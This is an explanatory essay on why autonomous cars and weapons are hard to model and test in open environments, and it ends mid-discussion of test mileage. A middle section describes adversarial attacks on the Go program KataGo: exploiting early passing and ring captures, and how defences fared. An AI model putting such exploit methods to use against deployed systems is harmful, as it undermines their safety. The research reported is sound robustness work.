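# Autonomous systems in environments too complex to model in advance, and what this does to their reliability

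## What an autonomous system must know about its surroundings

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings, works out what to do and does it, without a person directing each action. Examples include driverless taxis, underwater inspection vehicles and some weapons. In *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to uphold the laws of war, describes this process as a closed loop in which sensors take in data, control software processes the data, and the machine acts on the result.

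An autonomous system needs prior knowledge to interpret what its sensors detect. A camera delivers brightness values and a laser scanner delivers distances. To conclude from these that a child is about to step off the kerb, the system must already know what children look like, where the kerbs are, and how children near kerbs tend to move. Engineers supply this knowledge as maps, written rules, simulators or patterns learned from data, and together it forms the system's environment model. *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (Weyns and Andersson, 2023) treats such a model as a feature of computing in general, in that any program pairs a computation with a model of the domain it works in.

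Problems arise in open environments, where a system can meet kinds of object, event or behaviour that its designers did not list. Roads, seas and battlefields are all open. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) list modelling an unpredictable physical environment among the main external obstacles to verifying autonomous machines. One of their cases is a small underwater vehicle that uses sonar, without satellite positioning, to follow a pipe or cable through currents whose dynamics its builders only partly know.

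### One decision at a crossroads

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has published a series of posts on how its cars work. The posts are a company's account of its own product, but they are detailed enough for a reader to follow one decision through. Suppose a Waymo taxi is approaching an intersection while another car comes up the side street.

Waymo (2020) explains that before its vehicles drive themselves in a new area, staff manually drive vehicles fitted with sensors down every street. Lidar, a scanner that times reflected laser pulses, records the shape of the surroundings. The finished map includes lane lines, speed limits, traffic signals and stop signs.

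While driving, the car senses its surroundings with lidar, cameras and radar. Waymo says its radar measures distance and speed even in rain, fog and snow, and its cameras pick out traffic lights and construction zones from hundreds of metres away. The car needs prior knowledge even to locate itself. Satellite signals can fail in tunnels and between tall buildings, so software works out the car's position by matching the sensor readings against the stored map.

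Next the software sorts the readings into cars, cyclists, pedestrians and so on. Its prior knowledge for this step is a set of learned patterns, which can lead to errors. In the Fashion District of Los Angeles, hundreds of mannequins stand outside the shops, and Waymo flagged them while mapping the area because a car could mistake them for pedestrians about to cross.

The system must then predict what the other car will do. The map records a stop sign facing the side street, so the car will most likely stop at the line if it can. A car moving at speed *v* at distance *d* from the line must decelerate at *v*²/2*d* to stop in time. At 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and 30 metres out, that is 3.75 m/s², which is firm but ordinary braking. At 15 metres out it is 7.5 m/s², close to the most that tyres manage on dry asphalt, and the stop sign is no longer a good guide to what the car will do. These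 figures are illustrative; Waymo states only that its software responds when the crossing car is going too fast to stop. On packed snow, tyres manage perhaps 2 or 3 m/s², so even the car 30 metres away cannot stop. The lower friction changes the correct prediction, even though the measured speed, the distance and the map are the same.

Planning turns the predictions into a path and a speed, and it has to take traffic law into account. In San Francisco, for example, a car may not pass a bus stopped beside a marked "Safety Zone" at more than 10 mph, and Waymo includes those zones in its map. Acting, the last step, sends commands to the steering and brakes, on the assumption that the car will respond as usual.

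Newer software combines these steps. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large trained model with two front ends. One quickly fuses sensor data into objects and numerical codes. The other is a vision-language model, a network that handles images and text together, which Waymo trained with the help of Google's Gemini to interpret rare scenes. A decoder uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and to propose paths, which a separate onboard validation layer checks. Waymo's example of a rare scene is a burning vehicle. The lanes beside it may be physically clear, so geometry alone would allow the car to pass, but the vision-language model contributes a signal to turn around or take another route. In that case, part of the environment model comes from general training material that has little to do with driving.

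### A weapon that circles and waits

An autonomous weapon, by the ICRC's definition, is one that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once activated. *What are LAWS?*, an explainer from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), notes that there is no commonly agreed definition. Such weapons do not need artificial intelligence, and most run on simple written rules. The ICRC cites a 2017 count by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that found 154 existing systems with some autonomy in targeting, 49 of which met the ICRC's definition.

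A loitering munition is a drone with a built-in warhead that circles over an area until an operator, or its own sensors, finds a target. The Israeli Harpy is the standard autonomous example. Israel Aerospace Industries' brochure *HARPY* (2025) presents it as a fully autonomous weapon that searches for, identifies and destroys enemy radars. It detects radio emissions and compares them with a signature that its users programmed in beforehand. If they match, it flies at the source and detonates. It needs to predict very little, because a radar installation does not move out of the way.

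The Harpy's model of its environment is thus mostly a description of certain signals. Its users supply the assumption that anything emitting such a signal in the search area is a radar they want destroyed, with nobody nearby whom they must spare. That assumption has to hold for the whole flight. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* compares the Harpy with the HARM, a homing missile for the same kind of target. The HARM detonates about 4.5 minutes after launch, while the Harpy can search for 2.5 hours and cover more than 300 miles, so what its crew knew at launch has far longer to go out of date.

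Newer munitions carry more information about their surroundings. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) relays Ukrainian claims about a Russian drone first used in combat in February 2025. When jamming blocks satellite signals, the V2U reportedly navigates by comparing its camera footage with terrain imagery stored on a 128-gigabyte drive. An onboard AI module then reportedly searches for and selects targets. These claims come from Russia's opponent in the war and are based partly on inspection of recovered drones. Inspection can establish what hardware the drone carries more easily than how much it decides for itself.

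### Three senses of mapping in advance

People who ask whether developers can map an environment in advance may mean one of three things, and the answer depends on which.

A geometric map, such as Waymo's street maps or the V2U's terrain imagery, records where fixed things are. It becomes outdated when a road closes, so Waymo's cars check for changes by comparing live readings with the stored map. When the two differ, the cars reroute and share the change with the rest of the fleet. Even a correct map can be hard to use. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons* points out that terrain matching can be inaccurate at low altitude, where small drones fly.

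A list sets out the kinds of objects and events that can occur. Examples include the categories into which perception software sorts its readings and the Harpy's radar signatures. An international standard for driving, summarised in iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles*, also provides a hierarchy of static and dynamic conditions that developers can use to specify where a vehicle should work.

A learned model of how the world responds predicts what is likely to happen next, including in response to the machine's own actions. The prediction step at the crossroads relies on such a model, and so does the Waymo World Model, a simulator that Waymo (2026) announced in February. The simulator builds on a Google DeepMind system trained on a very large and varied set of videos. It generates camera and lidar data for scenes that no Waymo car has encountered, such as a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac.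 Engineers can also use it to rerun a recorded drive and see what would have happened if the car had kept going instead of yielding.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how realistic those responses are, because the announcement shows many scenes but gives no measurement of how closely a simulated elephant, or a simulated driver whom the car has just cut off, behaves like a real one. Adding an elephant to a simulation is easier than making it behave realistically. Two months earlier, Waymo had written that no amount of simulation can replicate the range of situations and reactions its cars meet when driving fully autonomously. That is compatible with the announcement, since a simulator can let the cars practice in more situations without covering all of them.

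A failure can concern any of these, and the repair differs. Suppose the two cars at the crossroads collide:

- The city took the stop sign away yesterday. The geometric map was wrong, and a new survey fixes it.
- The thing in the side street was a loose horse, and the software had no category for horses. The list was too short.
- It was an ordinary car, the sign was in place, and the driver came straight through because a police officer was waving him on. The map and the list were fine, and the model of how drivers respond was not.

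Hourly surveys of the intersection would have prevented only the first of these crashes.

In real cases, it is often hard to tell which part of a system's model was wrong, or whether any part was. In May 2025 the Ukrainian specialist Serhii Beskrestnov reported that seven V2U drones had attacked vehicles near a parcel depot, and people at a nearby market, in the village of Velykyi Burluk. If the targets were civilian and the drones picked them unaided, both of which Long War Journal treats as assumptions, the fault lay in how the drones told military from civilian targets, not in their terrain map. But the model may have had no error, because Ukrainian troops often use civilian vehicles and the drones' programmers may have deliberately made such vehicles legitimate targets.

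### The operational design domain

Developers can state the conditions in which they intend a system to function, such as place, weather, speed and time of day, instead of promising that it works everywhere. This set of conditions is called the system's operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) takes its definition from SAE J3016, a standard vocabulary for driving automation. Standardland's *ODD* adds two examples: a feature that drives only on access-controlled freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather with good lane markings, and a vehicle that stays within a fixed area, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph.

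Safety guidance from the University of York requires the vehicle to operate safely within its domain, detect when the domain's conditions no longer hold, and then reach a safe state, either by handing control to a human driver or by a minimum-risk manoeuvre such as stopping. Detection is simplest for conditions that are easy to measure, such as speed or time of day, and much harder for out-of-distribution inputs, meaning sensor data of a kind absent from the training data.

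That difficulty arises because such a domain specifies operating conditions but not most of the events that can occur under them. The 25 mph daylight domain excludes night driving and motorways, but a vehicle within it can still encounter a burning car or a loose horse.

Weyns and Andersson extend the idea to any computing system. They define the domain as a set of pairs (*u*, *c*), where *c* is a context and *u* is the usefulness that the system delivers there while still meeting its requirements and constraints. Performance can vary within the domain. In their example, a wireless sensor network can carry 30 packets of data a second under light interference but only 10 under the heaviest interference its design allows. They also argue that every system has such a domain, even if nobody has written it down, and that defining it completely is often difficult or impossible for a real system.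 Learned components add to the difficulty because a neural network produces outputs even for inputs unlike anything in its training set, and nobody can fully guarantee that those outputs are accurate. The documented domain can therefore differ from the one in which the system actually works, without anyone knowing where.

The concept now has a role in regulation. A June 2026 UN regulation on automated driving systems requires them to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and manufacturers must support this claim with simulation, track tests and real-world trials (UN News, 2026). The draft *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (GlobalAutoRegs) ties the operational design domain to each driving feature separately.

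Armed forces restrict weapons in comparable ways. In 2019 the ICRC found that existing autonomous weapons mostly defended ships, bases or territory against incoming projectiles, attacked only objects or vehicles, and operated autonomously for limited periods in places where few civilians were at risk, such as the open sea. If the Ukrainian reports are right, a V2U searching for targets over a village is outside nearly all of those limits.

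### Reliability and predictability

Reliability is the probability that a system does its task without failure for a stated time in stated conditions. Predictability is how well one can foresee what the system will do in a particular circumstance. The ICRC separates the two because a weapon can have one without the other.

The anti-personnel landmine is a clear example of a system that can be reliable without having predictable effects. A mine may detonate every time something above a set weight presses on it, which makes it highly reliable. It is also predictable in what the ICRC calls the narrow sense, since anyone can explain how it works. In the broad sense, which concerns the outcome, it is highly unpredictable, because the soldier who lays it cannot know who will step on it or when. The same is true of the Harpy, a loitering munition that attacks radars. It may find and hit a matching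 radar every time, but its operator does not know which radar it will attack, where, or who will be nearby. A system can also be predictable but unreliable, like a worn-out torch that fails one time in five.

A driverless car is also unpredictable in the broad sense, since nobody can say in advance which pedestrians it will brake for. This causes little concern because an unneeded stop usually does little harm. The ICRC's point matters when the action itself is destructive, and it then has legal consequences for the commander, who must be able to foresee the effects of an attack.

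According to the ICRC, a system's predictability and reliability depend on its environment, how it interacts with that environment and the complexity of its task, as well as on the machine itself. A system that behaves predictably in one place may stop doing so in another, so a reliability figure means little without the conditions it applies to. Machine learning can also make a system lose its narrow predictability, because even its developers may be unable to trace how an input led to an output.

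### Automatic or autonomous

In a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, distinguished automatic from autonomous machines by the environments they operate in. Automatic systems, such as household appliances, operate in a structured and predictable environment. Autonomous systems can function in an open environment, where circumstances are unstructured and changing, so their actions may be unpredictable.

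Other bodies distinguish automatic from autonomous systems differently. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe calls a system automatic if its process is set in advance and fully predictable, while the Australian Human Rights Commission calls a system autonomous if it performs its task without human input after activation. The ICRC describes a scale that runs from fixed actions, through responses to feedback, to the system's own analysis of its situation, and concludes that there is no clear technical distinction between "automated" and "autonomous".

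The Harpy shows why the choice of test matters. It is autonomous by the Australian test, and Heyns lists it as an autonomous weapon. It is hard to classify by the Council of Europe's test, because its users fix the target signature in advance but cannot foresee the result. Heyns's distinction is the most useful of these for questions of reliability, because it places the difficulty in the surroundings, and a simple machine can encounter that difficulty as easily as a sophisticated one. Its weakness is that openness is a matter of degree. A motorway has more structure than a market street and less than a factory floor, and Heyns offers no way to measure how much structure is enough.

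## Why some environments cannot be fully described in advance

Heyns's test places the difficulty in the surroundings, and later writers have tried to say exactly what the difficulty is. Ilachinski (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence & Autonomy*, a study for the American defence research organisation CNA, points to environments with so many possible states that nobody can specify them all beforehand or test them exhaustively. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, add that driverless cars will meet objects and events missing from their training, and that software has trouble recognising when it has gone beyond its operational limits. Made explicit, these worries form an argument with four premises:

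1. Any finite model of an open environment omits situations that the system will meet.
2. Some of these situations call for behaviour other than what the model recommends.
3. Nobody can rely on the system to notice that it is in such a situation.
4. Testing before deployment cannot closely bound how often such situations occur or what they cost.

Therefore, nobody can establish the system's reliability in the open environment in advance.

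The argument depends on all four premises. If the usual behaviour were right in every omitted situation, the omissions would do no harm. If the system always detected when it could not handle a situation, it could stop or call for help. If testers could show that harmful gaps turn up once in ten billion miles, a developer could state a reliability figure without knowing what the gaps were. A driverless car may still be very reliable on the day of its release, since the conclusion is only that no one could have shown this by then.

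The word "finite" in the first premise can be misleading, because a finite model can cover infinitely many cases. The braking formula from the crossroads, *v*²/2*d*, fits on one line and applies to every speed and distance. Its prediction failed on snow because the model left out friction. A large number of situations therefore does not by itself make a model incomplete. Incompleteness has at least five separate sources, and they do not all support the first premise equally well.

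### Combinations

Suppose a development team describes a street scene with 20 factors, such as the weather, the light, the road surface and the position of each nearby road user, and allows five values for each. That gives 5²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10¹³, different scenes. A simulator that ran one scene a second would take about 3 million years to run them all.

If most faults depend on one factor, or on two factors together, software testers can cover every pair of values without running most of the full combinations. Twenty factors form 190 pairs, and each pair of factors has 25 combinations of values, which makes 4,750 in all. Each test fixes a value for every factor, so it covers 190 of the 4,750 at once. Fewer than fifty well-chosen tests are enough to cover them all, which cuts the testing time from 3 million years to less than a minute.

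Pair coverage can miss hazards that arise only from a combination of three or more particular values. Any three factors have 125 combinations of values, so fifty tests can include at most 40% of them. For any four factors, they can include at most 8%. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) note in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* that an obstacle in one place may endanger a robot only if other obstacles stand in certain other places. On a street, a hazard might require a low sun, a wet road that reflects it and a pedestrian in pale clothes, where any two of these would cause no trouble. Testers can cover every set of three values, and then every set of four, but each step takes many more tests.

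A worse limitation is that pair coverage covers only the factors and values that the team wrote down. If the team's description has no entry for a police officer who overrules the traffic lights, no test drawn from it will include one.

The number of combinations is therefore mostly a problem for testers, who cannot try all 95 trillion scenes. A compact rule could still give the right answer in every scene if it took account of everything that mattered. The remaining four sources are reasons to doubt that it would.

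### Heavy tails

Hazards on the road may follow a heavy-tailed pattern, in which many kinds are each very rare but add up to a noticeable total. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 10,000 kinds of hazard and a car meets each kind once in 10 million miles on average. The car then meets a hazard about every 1,000 miles. Engineers who find and fix a hundred kinds remove only 1% of the total, whereas the same effort would remove nearly all of it if ten kinds accounted for nearly all the hazards.

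Koopman and Widen use this pattern to criticise ISO 21448, an international standard on hazards caused by incomplete requirements or technical limits rather than broken parts. The standard allows for improvement after release, but it relies on developers being able to find and deal with enough scenarios beforehand to make the first release acceptably safe. Koopman and Widen argue that this might be impossible with a heavy tail. They prefer UL 4600, another safety standard, which requires developers to keep measuring safety in the field and to correct the problems they find.

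Their claim is conditional because they do not measure how heavy the tail is on real roads. A city with wide streets and dry weather presumably has a lighter tail than one with trams, snow and street markets. Statisticians can use test records to estimate how much of a tail remains unseen, but only within limits.

### Change over time

Even a complete model of an environment becomes incomplete as the environment changes. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), the report of a workshop series under a US National Science Foundation grant, describes open environments as having no clear boundaries, evolving over time and sometimes changing abruptly. It concludes that a system's safety argument is useful only in its intended context, and that developers cannot make it once and for all.

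Environments can change over years or within minutes. A list of road users written in 2015 would probably have omitted the shared electric scooters that filled many city pavements a few years later, and an adult standing on a scooter at 20 km/h doesn't fit well into a category for pedestrians or one for cyclists. Koopman and Widen give a faster example, a sudden torrent of rain on a day with a sunny forecast. The designers may have foreseen heavy rain and excluded it from the operational design domain, but the car still has to handle the rain when it is caught in it.

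Updates correct for slow changes in the environment, but they also change the system, so earlier tests are weaker evidence of how it will behave. Earlier tests also become weaker evidence when a machine learns while in service. Ilachinski points out that one round of certification is not enough for such a machine, which would need retesting at intervals that depend on what it has encountered. In 2017, he considered the US Department of Defense's testing practices wholly inadequate for this.

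### What sensors cannot observe

A system with a complete list of possible events may still be unable to determine which one is happening. Koopman and Widen explain that some radar pulses produce no return, every sensor has a limited range, objects hide behind other objects, and noise degrades the remaining data. A driverless car may have an excellent model of children and parked vans and still be unable to detect whether a child is standing behind a particular van.

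Autonomous systems can pool their observations. Saidi (2023), in *Collective Reasoning for Safe Autonomous Systems*, imagines four cars at a junction with one pedestrian nearby. One car is closest and has the best angle, another is farthest and has the worst angle, and of the remaining two, one is closer while the other has the better angle. Sharing gives the cars more information, but they then need a rule for handling disagreement. If they all adopt the report of the best-placed car, a single mistake by that car misleads them all. If they take a vote, three cars with poor views can outvote the one that has detected the pedestrian. Saidi regards the choice of rule as an open problem.

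Some facts are hidden from all four cars. No camera or laser scanner records whether the pedestrian has decided to cross, and a patch of ice further down the road may look like a puddle until a tyre touches it.

A system can behave correctly even when some facts are hidden from it. A car that slows down beside every parked van allows for a child who might be behind it, without having to detect one. Harm comes when a model treats whatever it has not observed as absent. Developers cannot always avoid this, because a car that allowed for everything it could not see would hardly move.

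### Other agents who react

Data collected before a system is deployed describe how people behaved without it, but people adjust once it arrives. If pedestrians learn that a driverless taxi always brakes for them, more of them may step out in front of it, and the old records will understate how often this happens. If the developer then makes the taxi drive a little more assertively, the pedestrians may adjust again, so their behaviour depends partly on the model that has to describe it.

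Most road users who adjust to an autonomous vehicle have no wish to cause a crash, whereas an enemy in war looks for situations that a weapon handles badly. People's reactions to the system therefore leave much more serious gaps in an advance description of war than in one of traffic.

Together, the sources make the first premise very hard to deny for a street or a battlefield. Change and reaction are the strongest reasons, because even a developer with unlimited time and a perfect record of the past could not fully anticipate them. But this shows only that some situations are missing from the model, not that the system will do the wrong thing in them. An old problem from logic bears directly on whether it will.

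### The qualification problem

In 1960, John McCarthy proposed a program that would hold its knowledge as sentences in logic and deduce what to do. *Circumscription* (McCarthy, 1980) describes an obstacle he called the qualification problem, which is that nobody can list every condition an action needs to succeed. To cross a river by rowboat, for example, one needs oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. One can add these conditions to the rule for using boats, but then somebody will mention that the boat must not leak, or that the river must not be frozen. The rule becomes almost impossible to apply and is still incomplete.

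Traffic rules also have an open-ended list of exceptions. A car may proceed when the light is green unless a pedestrian is still crossing, a fire engine is coming through on red, an officer is holding up a hand, or the road on the far side has collapsed.

A model can omit many details, such as the colour of the fire engine, without affecting what the system should do. But an exception to a rule is a case in which following the rule is wrong. If the list of exceptions can never be completed, some of the situations missing from the model require different behaviour, as the second premise claims.

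McCarthy's remedy was a form of reasoning he called circumscription. A program using it assumes that the only objects with a certain property are those it can show to have it. If the property is preventing a boat from being used, the program can conclude that the boat will work unless its facts imply an obstacle. Adding the fact that the boat leaks cancels this conclusion, whereas in ordinary deduction a new fact never cancels a valid conclusion. Logicians call reasoning nonmonotonic when new facts can cancel its conclusions.

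Circumscription lets a program act on an incomplete list of relevant facts without making the list more complete. McCarthy describes its results as conjectures that the stated facts include all the relevant ones, and he notes that a program could either carry out its plan at once or look for further facts first. His main example is a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat for two, without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. A solver who proposes walking to the nearest bridge has misunderstood the puzzle. The conjecture is safe here because, by convention, a puzzle contains nothing relevant beyond what its text states or implies, but no such convention applies to a real river.

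### How the frame problem differs

The frame problem, often confused with the qualification problem, concerns what happens after an action rather than what must hold before it. Murray Shanahan's *The Frame Problem* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004) describes the challenge as representing an action's effects in logic without also having to represent a large number of obvious non-effects. Rowing across the river moves the boat but does not change its colour, the number of oars or the day of the week, and a logical program cannot deduce that these stay the same unless its facts imply it. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, listing each non-effect separately could require close to 100,000 statements.

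A default can replace nearly all of those statements: a property stays as it was unless a stated effect changes it. Making this default work properly took decades because of complications such as simultaneous actions and indirect effects. A later version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls the technical frame problem "more-or-less solved".

Solving the technical frame problem is no reason for confidence about open environments, because that problem is about writing down compactly what the programmer already knows. A similar default, that nothing prevents an action unless stated, is just as compact, but it can be false on any given day because of something nobody thought of.

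Learned systems have the same problem, even though nobody writes lists of preconditions for a neural network, because the training data take over the role of the list. Koopman and Widen give the example of training data with too few people in yellow clothing. A network trained on these data might fail to recognise a construction worker in yellow as someone directing traffic, or even as a person. In effect, it has learned an exception that no engineer would have written. They also describe a system that encounters the yellow tape around an emergency scene. It might correctly classify the tape as a flimsy strip of plastic that cannot damage the car, and so drive through it, even though the tape means that the car should keep out.

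### Go: a complete model that was not enough

The size of an environment alone does not make a model of it incomplete. In the board game Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. MathWorld, an online mathematics encyclopedia, gives the number of ways to leave each point empty, black or white as 3³⁶¹, or about 1.74 × 10¹⁷². Only some of these are legal positions. The ChessProgramming.org page *John Tromp* gives their exact number, which is about 2.08 × 10¹⁷⁰, far more than the 9.5 × 10¹³ street scenes. Yet the rules fit on a page and do not change, and both players see the whole board. A program with the rules can work out the exact result of any legal move in any position.

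Computers can play Go well despite the size of the game. Ilachinski reports that looking just three moves ahead in Go takes close to 250 trillion evaluations of positions, against roughly 2 billion in chess. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, used thousands of times fewer evaluations than IBM's Deep Blue had in its chess match against Garry Kasparov. It had learned which moves and positions were worth considering, so it could ignore nearly all the rest.

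In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) then showed how such a program can fail. They attacked KataGo, at the time the strongest publicly available Go program, by training a second program entirely on games against a fixed copy of it. The attacking program could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's internal values, and in the games it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

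A game of Go ends when both players pass. The researchers' first attacker exploited this rule by leading KataGo to pass too early, while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The researchers then patched KataGo so that it could not pass when passing could still affect the outcome, and trained a new attacker against the patched version.

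The second attacker found a different weakness. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling the last empty point next to it. The attacker let KataGo form a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring and captured it when KataGo failed to rescue it in time. Against the patched KataGo without search, the attacker won all 1,048 games. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that it won 97.3% of games against the original and 95.7% against the patched version when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which makes KataGo stronger than any human player. At 10 million positions per move, the attacker still won 72% of games. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

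The attacker loses to amateur Go players, although it beats a program that defeats professionals. Human experts have also learned the trick and used it to defeat several leading programs without help from a computer.

### Attempts at defence

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two of their own in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The retrained KataGo held up well against the original attacker. But when the researchers trained that attacker's successors further, one beat KataGo's December 2023 network in 65% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. FAR.AI, the research institute behind the project, reports in *Beyond the Board* that this attacker's win rate fell to 27% at 65,536 positions.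 The developer also added this attacker's games to the training, but another attacker beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games at 65,536 positions. A separate attacker, which used no ring, induced KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. It won 91% of games, though only against a fairly shallow search of 512 positions.

Tseng and colleagues next ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo then trained against them. The resulting program beat every attacker from the earlier rounds. A new attacker, trained with under 5% of the program's computation, won 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. The attacker from the last round did better against deep search, winning 42% of games at 65,536 positions per move. The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small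 neighbouring patches of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. This version lost 78% of games to a retrained attacker.

The defences made attacks take more resources, and several attacks became less effective when KataGo searched more deeply. Any one fixed attack was easy to stop, but no defence stopped new ones. This was true even though most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, all of which a human player finds about equally easy to handle.

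KataGo's developer offered an explanation in a comment on the LessWrong post *Go has been un-solved*. He suggested that a simple method for judging whether a group of stones is safe would work in more than 99.9% of cases, so training provides little pressure to learn the more complicated method that is always right. He was over 70% confident in the general picture, which included the limitations of convolutional networks. The result with the vision transformer counts against the part about convolutional networks. Tseng and colleagues think a more likely cause is self-play, which means training a program on games against itself, because an opponent with identical habits rarely leads it into unfamiliar positions.

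The size of Go matters to the four-premise argument, but only indirectly. KataGo has a complete model of the rules, which in principle determine the best move in every position against any opponent. The game is too large for any computer to calculate those moves, so KataGo relies on learned judgements about which positions are good, and those judgements were wrong about rings. Even if developers had a perfect description of a city, they would face the same problem, because a car would have only a fraction of a second to use it.

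The result applies only in part to driving. Wang and colleagues had a fixed copy of their opponent and years' worth of graphics-processor time to train against it, resources that pedestrians lack. Against opponents who play normally, KataGo remains far stronger than any human. The parallel is closer for weapons, because enemies have every reason to search for weak points and may capture a working copy. Searching is also getting easier. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method called MADRID that, without first training an attacker, finds situations in which a program blunders, and developers can use such methods as easily as enemies can.

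### A model need only capture what matters

A serious objection to all of this is that a model exists to guide action, and most differences between situations do not change what the system should do. To stop for an object in its lane, a car needs the distance to the object, its own speed and the grip of the road. It does not have to identify the object as a sofa, a horse or a fallen branch. More exactly, a model is good enough if, whenever it gives two situations the same description, at least one action is acceptable in both. Such a model may be very small even if the number of situations is infinite.

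The objection removes much of the problem. If only five of the 20 factors in the street scene affect when to brake, the 95 trillion scenes shrink to 3,125, and simulating them takes 52 minutes instead of 3 million years. It also explains why people can drive with very partial knowledge of their surroundings, and why AlphaGo could win while ignoring nearly everything it could have calculated. The fact that a model leaves things out is not enough to show that a system using it is unreliable.

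But someone has to know in advance which five factors matter. A team that tested only in a dry city would find that road grip never changed the right decision and might reasonably drop it from the model, but grip would become decisive at the first snowfall. The yellow tape presents the same problem. Describing objects by distance and solidity works for sofas and branches but fails for the tape, which matters because of what it means. If its developer is right, KataGo's method for judging groups captured what mattered in more than 99.9% of cases, and the attackers targeted the rest.

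Philosophers discuss this difficulty as a wider version of the frame problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry asks how people decide on the basis of what is relevant without first considering everything that is not. An engineer who wants to model only the relevant features has to answer the same question. Engineers usually rely on experience, which is a good guide as long as the future resembles the past. Systems that generalise well from what they have learned may be able to apply it in considerably less familiar conditions.

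The objection therefore does not refute the second premise, but it shows how weak that premise is. The premise is true as long as some omitted situations call for different behaviour, whether they occur once in a billion miles or once in a thousand. A developer could accept the first two premises and still release a very safe car, if there were a way to find out which of those rates was closer to the truth.

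## What testing can show about reliability when some situations are unseen

The obvious way to measure an autonomous system's reliability is to count its failures in trials, but the result depends on where the trials take place. A self-driving car that handles snow badly can complete trials in Phoenix without a failure because it almost never snows there.

Suppose testers sort the situations that a system meets into kinds. Let *pᵢ* be the share of all situations that are of kind *i*, and *fᵢ* the probability that the system fails in a situation of that kind. The probability that it fails in the next situation is then a sum over all the kinds:

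*P*(failure) = *p*₁*f*₁ + *p*₂*f*₂ + *p*₃*f*₃ + …

The shares add up to 1 and together form the operational profile, or how often each kind of situation occurs in actual use. The shares depend on the place and the users, while the failure probabilities depend on the system.

A hypothetical driverless car fails in one in a million ordinary situations and on one in ten flooded roads. In its home city, one situation in a million is a flooded road. Ordinary situations there cause about 1 failure per million situations and floods cause 0.1, for a total of 1.1. The company then expands to a city with poor drains, where 100 situations in a million are flooded roads. Floods now cause 10 failures per million situations, and the total rises tenfold to about 11, although the car has not changed.

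Only one in eleven failures in the home city involved a flood, compared with ten in eleven in the new city, so the home city's records would have given little warning. An army that tests a loitering munition over an empty desert range and then uses it near villages similarly changes the mix of situations in which it operates.

Multiplying each term by the average harm from that kind of failure turns the sum into the expected harm. If a failure in a flood does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, floods account for ten elevenths of the expected harm even in the home city, where they cause only one failure in eleven.

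### What a run without failures shows

A system that has never failed in testing still has some unknown probability of failure, and testers can put an upper limit on it. If the system fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, it gets through *n* trials without failing with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The limit is the value of *p* at which so clean a record would have only a 5% chance:

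(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 trials without a failure, testers can claim with 95% confidence that the system's failure rate is at most 3 in 1,000. The 95% means that if the true rate were any higher, fewer than one in twenty such tests would finish without a failure.

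The rule works without a list of possible situations. If the trials are a random sample of real use, situations that nobody thought of turn up in the trials as often as they do in service, and the limit of 3/*n* includes the failures they cause. This is a good reply to the argument's fourth premise, that testing before deployment cannot closely bound how often unmodelled situations occur or how much harm they do. A developer can bound the failures these situations cause without knowing what the situations are, given enough trials and a test environment that matches the one where the system will work. Whether the premise holds depends on how often developers can meet those two conditions.

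### Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers, treating each mile as a trial. In the United States in 2013, 32,719 people died in crashes over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. Driving that far without a death would show with 95% confidence that a fleet's death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

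A car can be much safer than a human driver and still fail this test. A car with a fifth of the human death rate would average 0.6 deaths in 275 million miles, so it would have only about a 55% chance of driving that far without one. If one death occurs, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet must drive to measure its failure rate to within 20%, and how far to show that the rate is 20% lower than the human one. The uncertainty in a count of *x* random events is roughly √*x*, so a 95% interval of plus or minus 20% requires 1.96/√*x* = 0.2, which gives 96 deaths. A fleet with the human death rate would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many.

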